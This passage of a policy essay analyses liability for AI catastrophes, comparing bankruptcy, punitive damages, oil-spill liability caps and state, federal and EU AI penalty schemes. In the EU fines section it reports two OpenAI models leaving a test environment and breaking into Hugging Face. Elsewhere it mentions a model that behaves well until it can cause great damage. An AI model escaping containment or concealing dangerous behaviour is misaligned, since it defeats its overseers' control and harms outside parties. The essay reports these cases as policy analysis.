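| 2 | Lawyers and others who run the bankruptcy, then some wages and taxes | What remains |
| 3 | Injured people, suppliers, and lenders without security | What remains, shared in proportion to their claims |
| 4 | Fines, penalties and punitive damages | What remains |
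| 5 | Shareholders | What remains |

A bankrupt developer can abandon its long-term contracts, such as those for computing. The other party then has a claim for its loss, which normally ranks equally with the claims of injured people. These claims could be very large, though they would be smaller than the sums the developer had promised to spend. A cloud provider could resell much of the computing it had reserved for the developer, and bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for future rent.

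Suppose a bankrupt developer has $60 billion left after paying its secured lenders and the costs of the case. It owes victims $100 billion, and suppliers and other creditors $140 billion. Each creditor receives 25 cents on the dollar, so victims get $25 billion. Another $10 billion in the company's bank account would bring victims only about $4 billion more. A $10 billion liability policy would bring them more than $8 billion extra, because the insurer's money goes to injured people and not to other creditors. Requiring insurance would therefore help victims much more than requiring the developer to hold the same amount in general assets.

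A court could instead reorganise the company and let it keep operating. Victims might then receive shares or payments over many years. As with TEPCO, their compensation would depend on the commercial success of the company that harmed them.

The Act would still leave many victims better off. If a catastrophe caused $100 billion in losses and the developer had $20 billion and no other large creditors, victims with an even chance of proving negligence would recover $10 billion on average under ordinary law. Under strict liability they would recover $20 billion if they could prove causation, which would still leave them $80 billion short.

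### Weil's case for charging more than the harm

Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages after smaller accidents, which a developer survives, to charge it for the part of a larger loss that it could never pay. In their comments to the California working group, Weil and Arnold wanted developers to face consequences when a limited harm suggests that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. An introduction to *Liability for AI Harms*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Weil, calls punitive damages his most provocative proposal.

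Let q be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs L, and let A be the most the developer can pay. The developer's own expected payments leave out q · (L − A) a year, which Weil calls uninsurable risk when insurance can't cover it either. If the same dangerous conduct causes a survivable accident with a yearly chance of s, a court could add punitive damages of

D = q · (L − A) / s

to each survivable accident. On average, the developer would then pay for the whole risk.

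Suppose a developer with $20 billion runs a model that each year has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $520 billion catastrophe and a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $50 million accident through the same weakness. The developer could not pay for $500 billion of the catastrophe's damage, which comes to $100 million a year on average. The punitive award for the smaller accident is $100 million divided by one fiftieth, or $5 billion.

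| Event | Expected harm a year | Developer's expected payment without punitive damages | With them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million accident | $1 million | $1 million | $101 million |
| $520 billion catastrophe | $104 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $105 million | $5 million | $105 million |

A safety measure that halved both risks for $30 million a year would save the developer only $2.5 million a year without punitive damages. With the $5 billion award, it would save $52.5 million, so the developer would buy it. The ARCH Act alone would not create this incentive, because it would not usually apply to a $50 million accident, and a developer with $20 billion could ignore most of the losses from the catastrophe.

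The method works only if survivable accidents are reasonably common. In this example, the developer could pay the award only if the smaller accident had at least about a 1 in 200 chance each year. At 1 in 500, the award would have to be $50 billion, which is more than the developer could pay. Some of the worst AI risks, such as a model that behaves well until it can cause great damage, may not produce a survivable accident first.

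### Proof, due process and innovation

A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and any error in that estimate would carry into the award. If the true chance were 1 in 5,000 but the jury believed 1 in 500, the award would be $50 billion instead of $5 billion. Published estimates of the nuclear subsidy differ by a factor of about 100, even though nuclear engineers have far more experience to draw on than people estimating AI risk.

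The court also has to consider which precautions the developer took. If a safety measure prevents catastrophes but not small accidents, a fixed award of $5 billion would give the developer almost no reason to adopt it. The court would have to lower the award for a developer that had reduced the risk of catastrophe, which would require understanding its safety work in detail.

One reply is that developers themselves produce much of the evidence. They test for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public described extraordinary risks from its models over many pages, according to Factkeepers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation would make oversight possible and reduce the legal exposure of responsible developers. Documentation would help more if the law required it, since a developer that expects a $5 billion award has a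 reason not to write down its worst estimates. Another reply is that insurers and regulators must make similar guesses, but they can revise theirs every year, while a jury makes one guess about one company, just after an accident that may make a larger one seem more likely than it was.

The constitutional objection is probably harder to overcome. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely satisfy due process. The award in the example is 100 times the compensatory damages. Supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people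 outside the lawsuit, and added that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

State law also restricts punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop, and many states cap them. The ARCH Act does not mention punitive damages, so each state's existing rules would apply.

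A legislature could avoid some of these problems by having the state collect the $5 billion as a charge for the risk, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines might still limit the charge. The state could put the money into a fund for future victims. Under ordinary punitive damages, the people hurt in a $50 million accident would instead receive a $5 billion windfall, and the developer would have $5 billion less for the victims of any later catastrophe.

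Critics of strict liability and punitive damages expect both to slow a useful technology. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. The ARCH Act's compute test largely spares small developers. But the act invites conflict between states, because it covers any model available in a state that adopts it, apparently even when the harm happens elsewhere. One large state could in effect set the rule for the whole country.

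Weil and Arnold reply that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be worth building. This is not always true, because developers don't receive all the benefits. Suppose the model in the example earns its developer $60 million a year and gives users another $80 million of benefit they don't pay for. The total benefit of $140 million exceeds the expected harm of $105 million, but a developer liable for all the harm would withdraw the model. A public subsidy for the benefits would solve this better than a cap on liability, but legislators who adopt full liability without a subsidy should expect to lose some models worth having.

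### The federal drafts of autumn 2026

The Trump administration has also embraced liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better than new regulation. But few precedents show whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show for an agent acting on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

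Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026 (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc describes it as a form of strict liability, under which developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A rival bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to negligence, since it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Stanciuc's summary of the CLAIM Act mentions no damages cap, insurance requirement or compensation fund. If the final text has none of these, victims would have an uncapped claim against developers with limited assets,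 as they would under the ARCH Act.

The SAFE AI Act mainly concerns safety. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. It does not mention a cap on damages, compulsory insurance or a fund.

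The sponsors describe the SAFE AI Act as a floor for state law, so a state could probably still pass the ARCH Act alongside it. Neither federal draft is law, and their sponsors will almost certainly need to introduce them in the next Congress because the present one ends in early January 2027.

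## Oil spills: limits set by ship size and the exceptions that remove them

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the owner of a leaking tanker or oil well strictly liable up to a cap, but removes the cap if the owner was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. The Price-Anderson cap applies no matter how careless the operator was, and the ARCH Act has no cap.

### From the Torrey Canyon to the Exxon Valdez

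An American law of 1851 let shipowners limit their liability to the value of the ship after the accident, so the limit fell as the damage to the ship got worse. In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England and lost its whole cargo of about 32 million gallons of crude oil, according to Offshore Engineer's *OPA '90 and Deepwater Horizon* (2026). Only a lifeboat worth about $50 survived, and the owner asked a New York court to limit its liability to that amount. Britain and France eventually settled for £3 million.

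The wreck led other governments to agree on international rules for tanker spills. Congress spent most of the 1980s debating what to do, partly because members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. In March 1989, the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil.

At the time of the Exxon Valdez spill, the main federal law, the Clean Water Act, generally limited a ship's liability for clean-up to $150 per gross ton. Gross tons measure a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight. For the Exxon Valdez, the limit was about $14 million. A separate law for oil from the Alaska pipeline made up to $100 million available. Exxon spent about $2 billion on the clean-up, which few other shipowners could have afforded.

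Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. It covers clean-up costs, damage to natural resources and economic losses, including lost profits. The federal cap does not apply to claims under state law, as the Environmental Law Institute notes, and several coastal states set no limit.

### The limits and the federal fund

For each ship in the table, the limit is the higher of the two amounts.

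| Source of the oil | Limit in 1990 | Present limit | Does the limit cover clean-up costs too? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double-hull tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million | $2,500 per gross ton or about $21.5 million | Yes |
| Single-hull tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million | $4,000 per gross ton or about $29.6 million | Yes |
| Ship that is not a tanker | $600 per gross ton or $500,000 | $1,300 per gross ton or about $1.1 million | Yes |
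| Offshore well or platform | $75 million | $167.8 million | No, the operator pays those without limit |

The ship limits come from the Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (2022). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which oversees offshore leases, sets the limit for wells and platforms.

The Act has always required the government to adjust the limits for inflation at least every three years, but it did not adjust the limit for offshore wells for 24 years. That limit was still $75 million at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, when adjusting for inflation would have raised it to about $125 million. BOEM (2014) raised it to $133.65 million. Another increase followed in 2016, but the next took seven years. BOEM (2023) explains that without these adjustments, inflation would shift the risk from oil companies to the federal fund.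 The agency can't raise the limit by more than inflation, so a larger increase would need an act of Congress.

Tonnage is a sensible basis for liability limits because a bigger tanker can spill more oil and an owner can't easily disguise a ship's size. But tonnage doesn't reflect where the ship sails or what it carries. Heavy oil on a rocky coast costs far more to clean up than the same amount of light oil in the open sea. The merit of tying AI penalties to revenue or training compute likewise depends on how closely those measures track the possible harm.

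Above the owner's limit, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay up to $1.5 billion per spill. An owner that has spent more than its limit can ask the fund for the difference. In 2004 the tanker Athos I hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River. The owner's limit was about $45 million, and the fund reimbursed it for another $88 million of clean-up costs.

Oil companies have paid for most of the fund through a tax on each barrel. The tax began at 5 cents in 1990, lapsed from 1995 to 2006, and later rose to 9 cents (Congressional Research Service, *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*, 2025). It expired again at the end of 2025 (IRS, *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration*, 2026), and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. The fund can manage without the tax for now, because it held $9.6 billion in September 2024 and earned $362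 million in interest that year, more than it has recently been spending.

Like the retrospective premiums in the nuclear scheme, the tax did not reward careful companies. The owner of a million-barrel cargo owed $90,000 in tax regardless of the ship's age or safety record.

Suppose a double-hull tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez, about 95,000 gross tons, causes $3 billion of clean-up costs and damage today. Its liability limit is $2,500 per gross ton, or $237.5 million. The owner has $1 billion of insurance and no other assets.

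| | Cap holds | Court lifts the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's insurer pays | $237.5 million | $1 billion |
| Federal fund pays | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Nobody pays under the Act | About $1.26 billion | $500 million |

The insurance figure is realistic, because shipowners' mutuals insure most large tankers and offer up to $1 billion of cover for oil pollution, more than four times this ship's limit. Owners would need less cover if they could rely on the American cap.

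### How an owner loses the cap

The U.S. Code removes the cap if any of the following was the "proximate" cause of the spill, meaning a cause close enough to it for the law to count:

- gross negligence
- wilful misconduct
- violation of an applicable federal safety, construction or operating regulation

It does not matter whether the responsible company itself was at fault, or an employee, an agent or a contractor. (The one exception concerns companies whose only contract is for carriage by rail.) The company also loses the cap if it does any of these things after the spill:

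- fails to report the spill as the law requires, when it knows or has reason to know of it
- fails to give all the reasonable cooperation and assistance that officials request for the clean-up
- disobeys a government clean-up order without sufficient cause

The exceptions in the second list require no causal link. An owner could lose its cap because the captain waited a day to report a leak, even if the delay did no harm. This gives owners a strong reason to report early when they might otherwise hope nobody notices.

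The exception for breaking a regulation is the broadest. Federal rules cover tanker crews' working hours, equipment checks and navigation, so a single mistake by a tired officer can remove the liability limit if it breaks one of these rules and leads to the spill. The Standard Club, a shipowners' insurer, warned its members about this exception when it sent them the new limits.

Most other shipping nations follow the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, under which owners almost never lose their limit. Claimants must prove that the damage resulted from the owner's personal act or omission, and that the owner either intended the damage or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result". An earlier version of the convention, from 1969, removed the limit if the owner was personally at fault. Governments gave up that easier test in return for higher limits. (Illinois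 SB 3444, an AI bill, also makes recklessness the dividing line.)

If a manager postpones a hull repair that federal rules require, and the hull cracks and spills oil, the owner loses its cap in the United States because breaking the rule caused the spill. Under the convention, the owner would keep its cap unless claimants showed that the manager was senior enough to count as the owner and knew that pollution would probably follow. A manager who never thought about the danger would not meet that test. Few would meet it, because people seldom send a ship to sea when they think it will probably break up, since they would lose the ship too.

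### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well leaked more than 100 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act set no limit on BP's liability for clean-up costs, but capped its liability for other damage at $75 million unless an exception applied.

BP never relied on the cap. In June, under pressure from the Obama administration, it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. Claims Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* (2010) reports that BP's lawyers caused confusion about its position at a court hearing in October, and the judge asked the company to clarify. In writing, BP (2010) waived the limit, noted that it had already paid claims "many times over" that amount, and denied gross negligence. The rig's owner, Transocean,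 and BP's two partners in the well, Anadarko and MOEX, had not waived their limits, and BP urged them to.

BP probably gave up little by waiving its cap. To keep it, the company would have had to show that neither it nor any of its contractors had caused the spill by violating a federal rule, and a year later the offshore regulator cited BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton for such violations. BP also wanted to keep drilling in American waters, where the government awards the leases.

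The claims fund paid people quickly. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 2001 attacks, distributed more than $6 billion to about 220,000 people and businesses in roughly 18 months. Those who accepted a final payment had to give up their right to sue BP. After the Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, fishermen and other victims waited until 2008 for the Supreme Court to settle their punitive damages, which it cut to about $500 million.

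Deciding how careless BP had been took much longer than paying most of the claims. Judge Carl Barbier held a trial in 2013 and issued 153 pages of findings in September 2014. He blamed BP for 67 percent of the accident, Transocean for 30 percent and Halliburton for 3 percent (Occupational Health & Safety, *BP Exploration & Production Found Grossly Negligent in Macondo Spill*, 2014). His main conclusion was that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

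Since BP had waived its cap, the finding of gross negligence mattered mainly for civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, where it raised the maximum from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. BP objected that Barbier had relied on expert evidence he had promised to exclude (Fisk and Calkins, 2014, *BP Seeks Review of 'Gross Negligence' Ruling*). At that point the company faced up to $18 billion in penalties. Barbier refused to change the finding, and in 2015 BP agreed to a $5.5 billion penalty within a wider settlement.

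The parties also disagreed about the meaning of gross negligence. BP argued that it required a guilty state of mind, but Barbier held that an extreme departure from reasonable care was enough. *Gross Negligence under the US Clean Water Act and General Maritime Law* (Van Hende and Wawryk, 2014) analyses the ruling. Congress had not defined the term when it used it in an exception that lifts the cap, and BP could still dispute its meaning 24 years later, with billions of dollars at stake.

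BP (2016) put the total cost of the accident at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax. The $17.6 billion difference, more than a quarter of the cost, came from lower tax bills, so taxpayers shared the loss even without a public layer. BP is still paying, and its finance chief reported $1.2 billion of payments towards the settlement in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The Congressional Research Service puts the total for all the companies involved at about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, which makes the $75 million cap about one thousandth of the total.

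BP could pay for nearly all the harm it risked and had little hope of keeping its liability cap after a careless mistake. Yet a presidential commission found that many of the decisions that made the blowout more likely saved BP and its contractors time and money. As with TEPCO, the threat of a huge bill had little effect on managers who did not expect the accident.

### The same spill from a smaller company

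Suppose a company with $3 billion had owned the well, and the spill caused $15 billion of clean-up costs and $45 billion of other losses. The clean-up alone would cost five times what the company had, so the company could pay no more even if a court lifted the cap on damages. The company's $3 billion and the fund's $1.5 billion would cover 7.5 percent of the total. Much of that would go to the clean-up, leaving fishermen and hotel owners with very little.

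Insurance would not fill the gap, because the Act never requires offshore operators to prove that they can pay more than $150 million. Partners might help. Anadarko and MOEX, which together owned 35 percent of Macondo, paid BP a total of about $5 billion, but a small operator's partners may be small too. The Congressional Research Service warns that a similar spill involving other companies could affect the federal fund very differently.

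Members of Congress tried and failed to raise the cap in 2010, some of them to $10 billion. Senator Lisa Murkowski blocked one attempt, arguing that only the largest oil companies could get that much insurance. She was partly right, since a $10 billion insurance requirement might well have driven smaller companies out of deep water. But most of those companies would have been judgment-proof, so losing them would not necessarily have been bad.

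### The international funds and the Prestige

Countries outside the American system mostly rely on three layers of compensation, with amounts set in special drawing rights (worth about $1.40 each in 2025). For a tanker of 95,000 gross tons, the layers work as follows.

| Layer | Who pays | Total available, including lower layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipowner's limit | The owner, through compulsory insurance | About $86 million |
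| 1992 Fund | Companies in about 120 countries that receive oil by sea | About $284 million |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in the roughly 30 countries that have joined | About $1.05 billion |

The owner's limit is 4.51 million units of account for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 for each additional ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million. The limits for owners and for the 1992 Fund do not adjust automatically for inflation and were last raised in November 2003.

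Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute to the 1992 Fund in proportion to the amount it receives. The fund raises most of the money after a spill. A Japanese refinery may therefore help pay for an accident in Spain involving a ship it never hired. The layers spread the cost widely, but shipowners, inspectors and the companies that hire ships remain responsible for preventing spills.

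In November 2002 the Prestige, a 26-year-old single-hull tanker, broke up off north-western Spain and released about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which fouled the coasts of Spain and France. The owner's liability was limited to about €23 million. The Supplementary Fund did not yet exist, and the 1992 Fund's contribution brought the total available to only about €172 million.

When valid claims exceed the money available, the 1992 Fund must pay the same percentage of every claim. It couldn't know in 2003 how large the total claims would be, and overpaying early claimants would have left less for later ones. So it first paid 15 percent of each approved claim, and raised this to 30 percent in 2006. A fisherman with an approved loss of €40,000 would have received €6,000 from the fund at first, and another €6,000 three years later.

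Spanish courts later put the losses at about €1.6 billion, nearly ten times what the two layers could pay. The Spanish government had already paid many fishermen itself and taken over their claims, so taxpayers bore much of the shortfall. If the Supplementary Fund, which governments created in 2003, had existed a year earlier and covered both countries, it would have raised the compensation available to about €950 million, or roughly 60 percent of the losses.

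In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court decided that the Prestige's owner had been reckless enough to lose its liability limit. The court held the ship's insurer liable for up to $1 billion, the most the policy covered. The insurer fought the judgment in the English courts for years. Even the strict international test can therefore lead to long litigation when a loss is large enough, and claimants who win may struggle to collect.

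### Spills after 1990

Large oil spills from tankers have become much rarer. ITOPF, an industry body that advises on spills, counted an average of about 25 spills of more than 700 tonnes a year worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. The largest fall came before the Oil Pollution Act, and the decline continued in countries where owners almost never lose their liability limits.

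American evidence suggests somewhat more strongly that liability helps prevent spills. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, whose outer layer can be damaged without releasing oil, and phased out single-hull tankers by 2015. In 1998 the National Research Council found that spills in American waters had fallen sharply from 1991, even though most tankers still had single hulls. It credited owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, stricter inspections and the Act's liability rules. But the Act also introduced response plans and other safety measures, and the Coast Guard was inspecting foreign ships more closely, so the timing of the decline does not show how much liability contributed.

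Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62 percent in tanker accidents and 20 percent in barge accidents. Fear of liability might eventually have led owners to choose double hulls, but the law made them mandatory.

Tougher liability may also change who carries the oil. The Act generally makes a ship's owner or operator liable, but not the company whose oil is on board, so an oil company can avoid federal liability by hiring someone else's tanker. In June 1990, as Congress was finishing the Act and states were adopting unlimited liability, Royal Dutch/Shell announced that its own tankers would stop delivering to nearly all American ports. Many independent tankers belong to companies that own a single ship, so a spill could leave victims with a poorer defendant than Shell.

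Several things limit this problem. Ships must carry proof that they can pay up to their limit before they enter American ports. In 1993, oil companies began sharing inspection reports on the tankers they hire, since a spill of their oil would still hurt their reputation. In 2010, Congress made cargo owners liable too if their oil travels in a single-hull tanker.

### Stronger incentives, harder pricing

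A cap with exceptions rewards care in a way that a fixed cap does not, because a careful owner is more likely to keep it. If π is the chance that a court removes the cap C after a spill, an owner that can pay the whole loss L should expect a spill to cost it

π · L + (1 − π) · C.

Take the tanker with a $237.5 million cap, and suppose a spill would cost $1 billion. The chances below are invented for illustration.

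| Test for removing the cap | Chance of losing it, careful owner | Chance of losing it, careless owner | Expected cost of a spill, careful owner | Expected cost of a spill, careless owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 10 percent | 90 percent | $314 million | $924 million |
| International | 1 percent | 5 percent | $245 million | $276 million |

Carelessness makes a spill more likely. It also nearly triples the expected cost of a spill under the American test and raises it by about an eighth under the international test.

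The wider test also gives both sides more to dispute. In this example, a finding that someone broke a safety rule is worth $762.5 million to the victims, so they will search the ship's logbooks for violations and the owner will contest any they allege. An insurer covering the full loss has to estimate both the chance of a spill and how a judge, several years later, will describe the crew's conduct.

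The insurance market's response to the Act shows that the second problem is manageable. The mutual insurers that cover most tankers refused to provide the proof of funds that ships needed from 1994, partly because victims could use it to sue them directly. Shipowners warned that oil imports might stop, but new companies began selling the required guarantees and tankers kept coming. The guarantees were possible partly because the Act caps the guarantor's liability at the amount it has guaranteed, even when the shipowner loses its own cap. The guarantor can therefore set its price knowing the most it could lose, while claimants can still pursue a careless owner's other assets and insurance.

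## AI penalties tied to revenue or to training compute

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have capped the penalty for a harmful violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Legislators can use training compute, like a ship's tonnage, as a measure that grows with what they are regulating. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and California and New York have since chosen fixed sums, while the European Union uses a share of revenue.

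### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers had to take reasonable care to stop these models from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could seek a penalty tied to the cost of the model's training compute if a violation hurt someone, damaged property, led to theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The limit rose to 30 percent of that cost for any later violation.

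The bill priced the compute at the average market rate for cloud computing at the time of training, so a developer that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount could not use its lower costs to reduce the limit.

Suppose a training run takes 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. (These figures are invented but realistic.)

- In an hour, one chip performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the run needs 200 million chip-hours.
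- At $3 an hour, those chip-hours cost $600 million.
- The most the developer could owe is $60 million for a first violation and $180 million for each later one.

The bill did not specify which chips set the market price, which affects the calculation because newer chips usually do more work per dollar. It was also unclear about fine-tuned models. If a second company spent $60 million fine-tuning the $600 million model, its limit might be 10 percent of its own spending, or $6 million. If "the computing power used to train" the model included the original run, the limit would be 10 percent of $660 million, or $66 million.

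The penalties would have gone to a state law enforcement fund. The attorney general could also have recovered monetary and punitive damages, and the bill set no cap on either.

### California and New York choose fixed sums

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, described the new law as "more focused on transparency". A large developer can incur the penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework.

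An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the reduction from that amount among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Another change raised the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million.

Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the $1 million penalty limit applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, but SB 53 does not limit victims' claims under other laws. One disaster could also involve several violations, so a developer that ignored its safety framework, lied about doing so and failed to report the accident might owe $3 million.

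New York made a similar change in two steps. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, capped penalties at 5 percent of the total computing cost of all the developer's frontier models, and at 15 percent for later violations. The version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature passed replaced these percentages with $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for much lower penalties, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the resulting amounts "modest". The final figures are in an amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Hochul had signed the amendment by late March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The amended act takes effect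 on 1 January 2027.

The last column below shows the limit for a developer that has trained five frontier models at $600 million each.

| Text | First violation | Later violations | Limit for a first violation in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10 percent of one model's computing cost | 30 percent | $60 million |
| SB 53 (enacted) | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
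| RAISE Act, as introduced | 5 percent of all frontier models' computing cost | 15 percent | $150 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |

New York's original percentage was half of California's, but it produced a higher limit for this developer because it applied to every frontier model the company had trained. The limit would also have grown with each new frontier model.

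Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also replaced New York's test for large companies, which was based on computing costs, with California's $500 million revenue test. In both states, revenue therefore determines whether a company can face the main penalties, but not how large those penalties can be. New York can separately charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement.

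In the worked example that opened the discussion of caps, a safety measure cost $30 million a year. If skipping it counted as one violation a year, a developer would save money by paying the $1 million fine, even if the state caught every violation. Under New York's original percentage, a 1 in 5 chance of the maximum $150 million fine would have been enough to justify the measure. SB 1047's $60 million fine would have required a 1 in 2 chance, and the violation would also have had to cause harm or an imminent threat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the SB 1047 penalties steep, but for a large developer they were steep only compared with the penalties that replaced them.

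### European fines on worldwide turnover

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. If a provider breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, the European Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include withholding documents and refusing to give the Commission access to a model for testing.

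The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, along with any commitments the company has made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 99 covers other violations. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* gives the maximum fines as 7 percent of turnover or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, and 3 percent or €15 million for breaches of many other duties. The higher figure normally applies here too. But for small firms and start-ups, the lower figure applies under Article 99, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance guide. Article 101 has no such exception.

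The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they include evaluating models and restricting access to the European market. For a developer with many European customers, losing that market could cost far more than a fine of 3 percent of turnover, so the power to restrict access may be the stronger deterrent.

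The EU's AI Office began enforcement with requests for information, sending the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities, which enforce many of the Act's other rules, were further behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

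The deterrent effect of a fine depends as much on the chance of detection as on the percentage of revenue. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If the Commission finds and punishes one violation in ten, a developer facing a €2 billion fine would pay €200 million per violation on average. That is still far more than the $1 million that California could collect with perfect enforcement.

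### How well training compute tracks danger

Training compute is a plausible measure of danger because, with similar methods, more compute usually produces a more capable model. A developer also knows roughly what its maximum penalty will be before it starts training. But SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act tied their penalty limits to the cost of compute, which can fall while the danger stays the same.

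Suppose a rival repeats the training run of 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations two years later, when the same chips rent for $1.50 an hour. Its model is equally dangerous, but the maximum penalty for a first violation under SB 1047 is $30 million instead of $60 million. At 50 cents an hour, the run would cost $100 million and the bill would not cover the model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's operations threshold, but not removed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

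A legislature could avoid this problem by setting a fixed price, such as $17 million for every 10²⁶ operations. That would not help if developers learned to build equally capable models with fewer operations.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, creates a wider gap. Suppose a company spends $20 million distilling a model that cost $600 million to train, and the result keeps most of the larger model's abilities. The first RAISE Act would have counted the result as a frontier model, but its main penalties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. The company would have escaped them if it had trained nothing else. If the original developer did the distilling, the new model would raise that developer's penalty limit by only $1 million. A legislature could base the distilled model's limit on the larger model's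 cost, but it might be difficult to prove where the answers came from when a company had collected them without permission.

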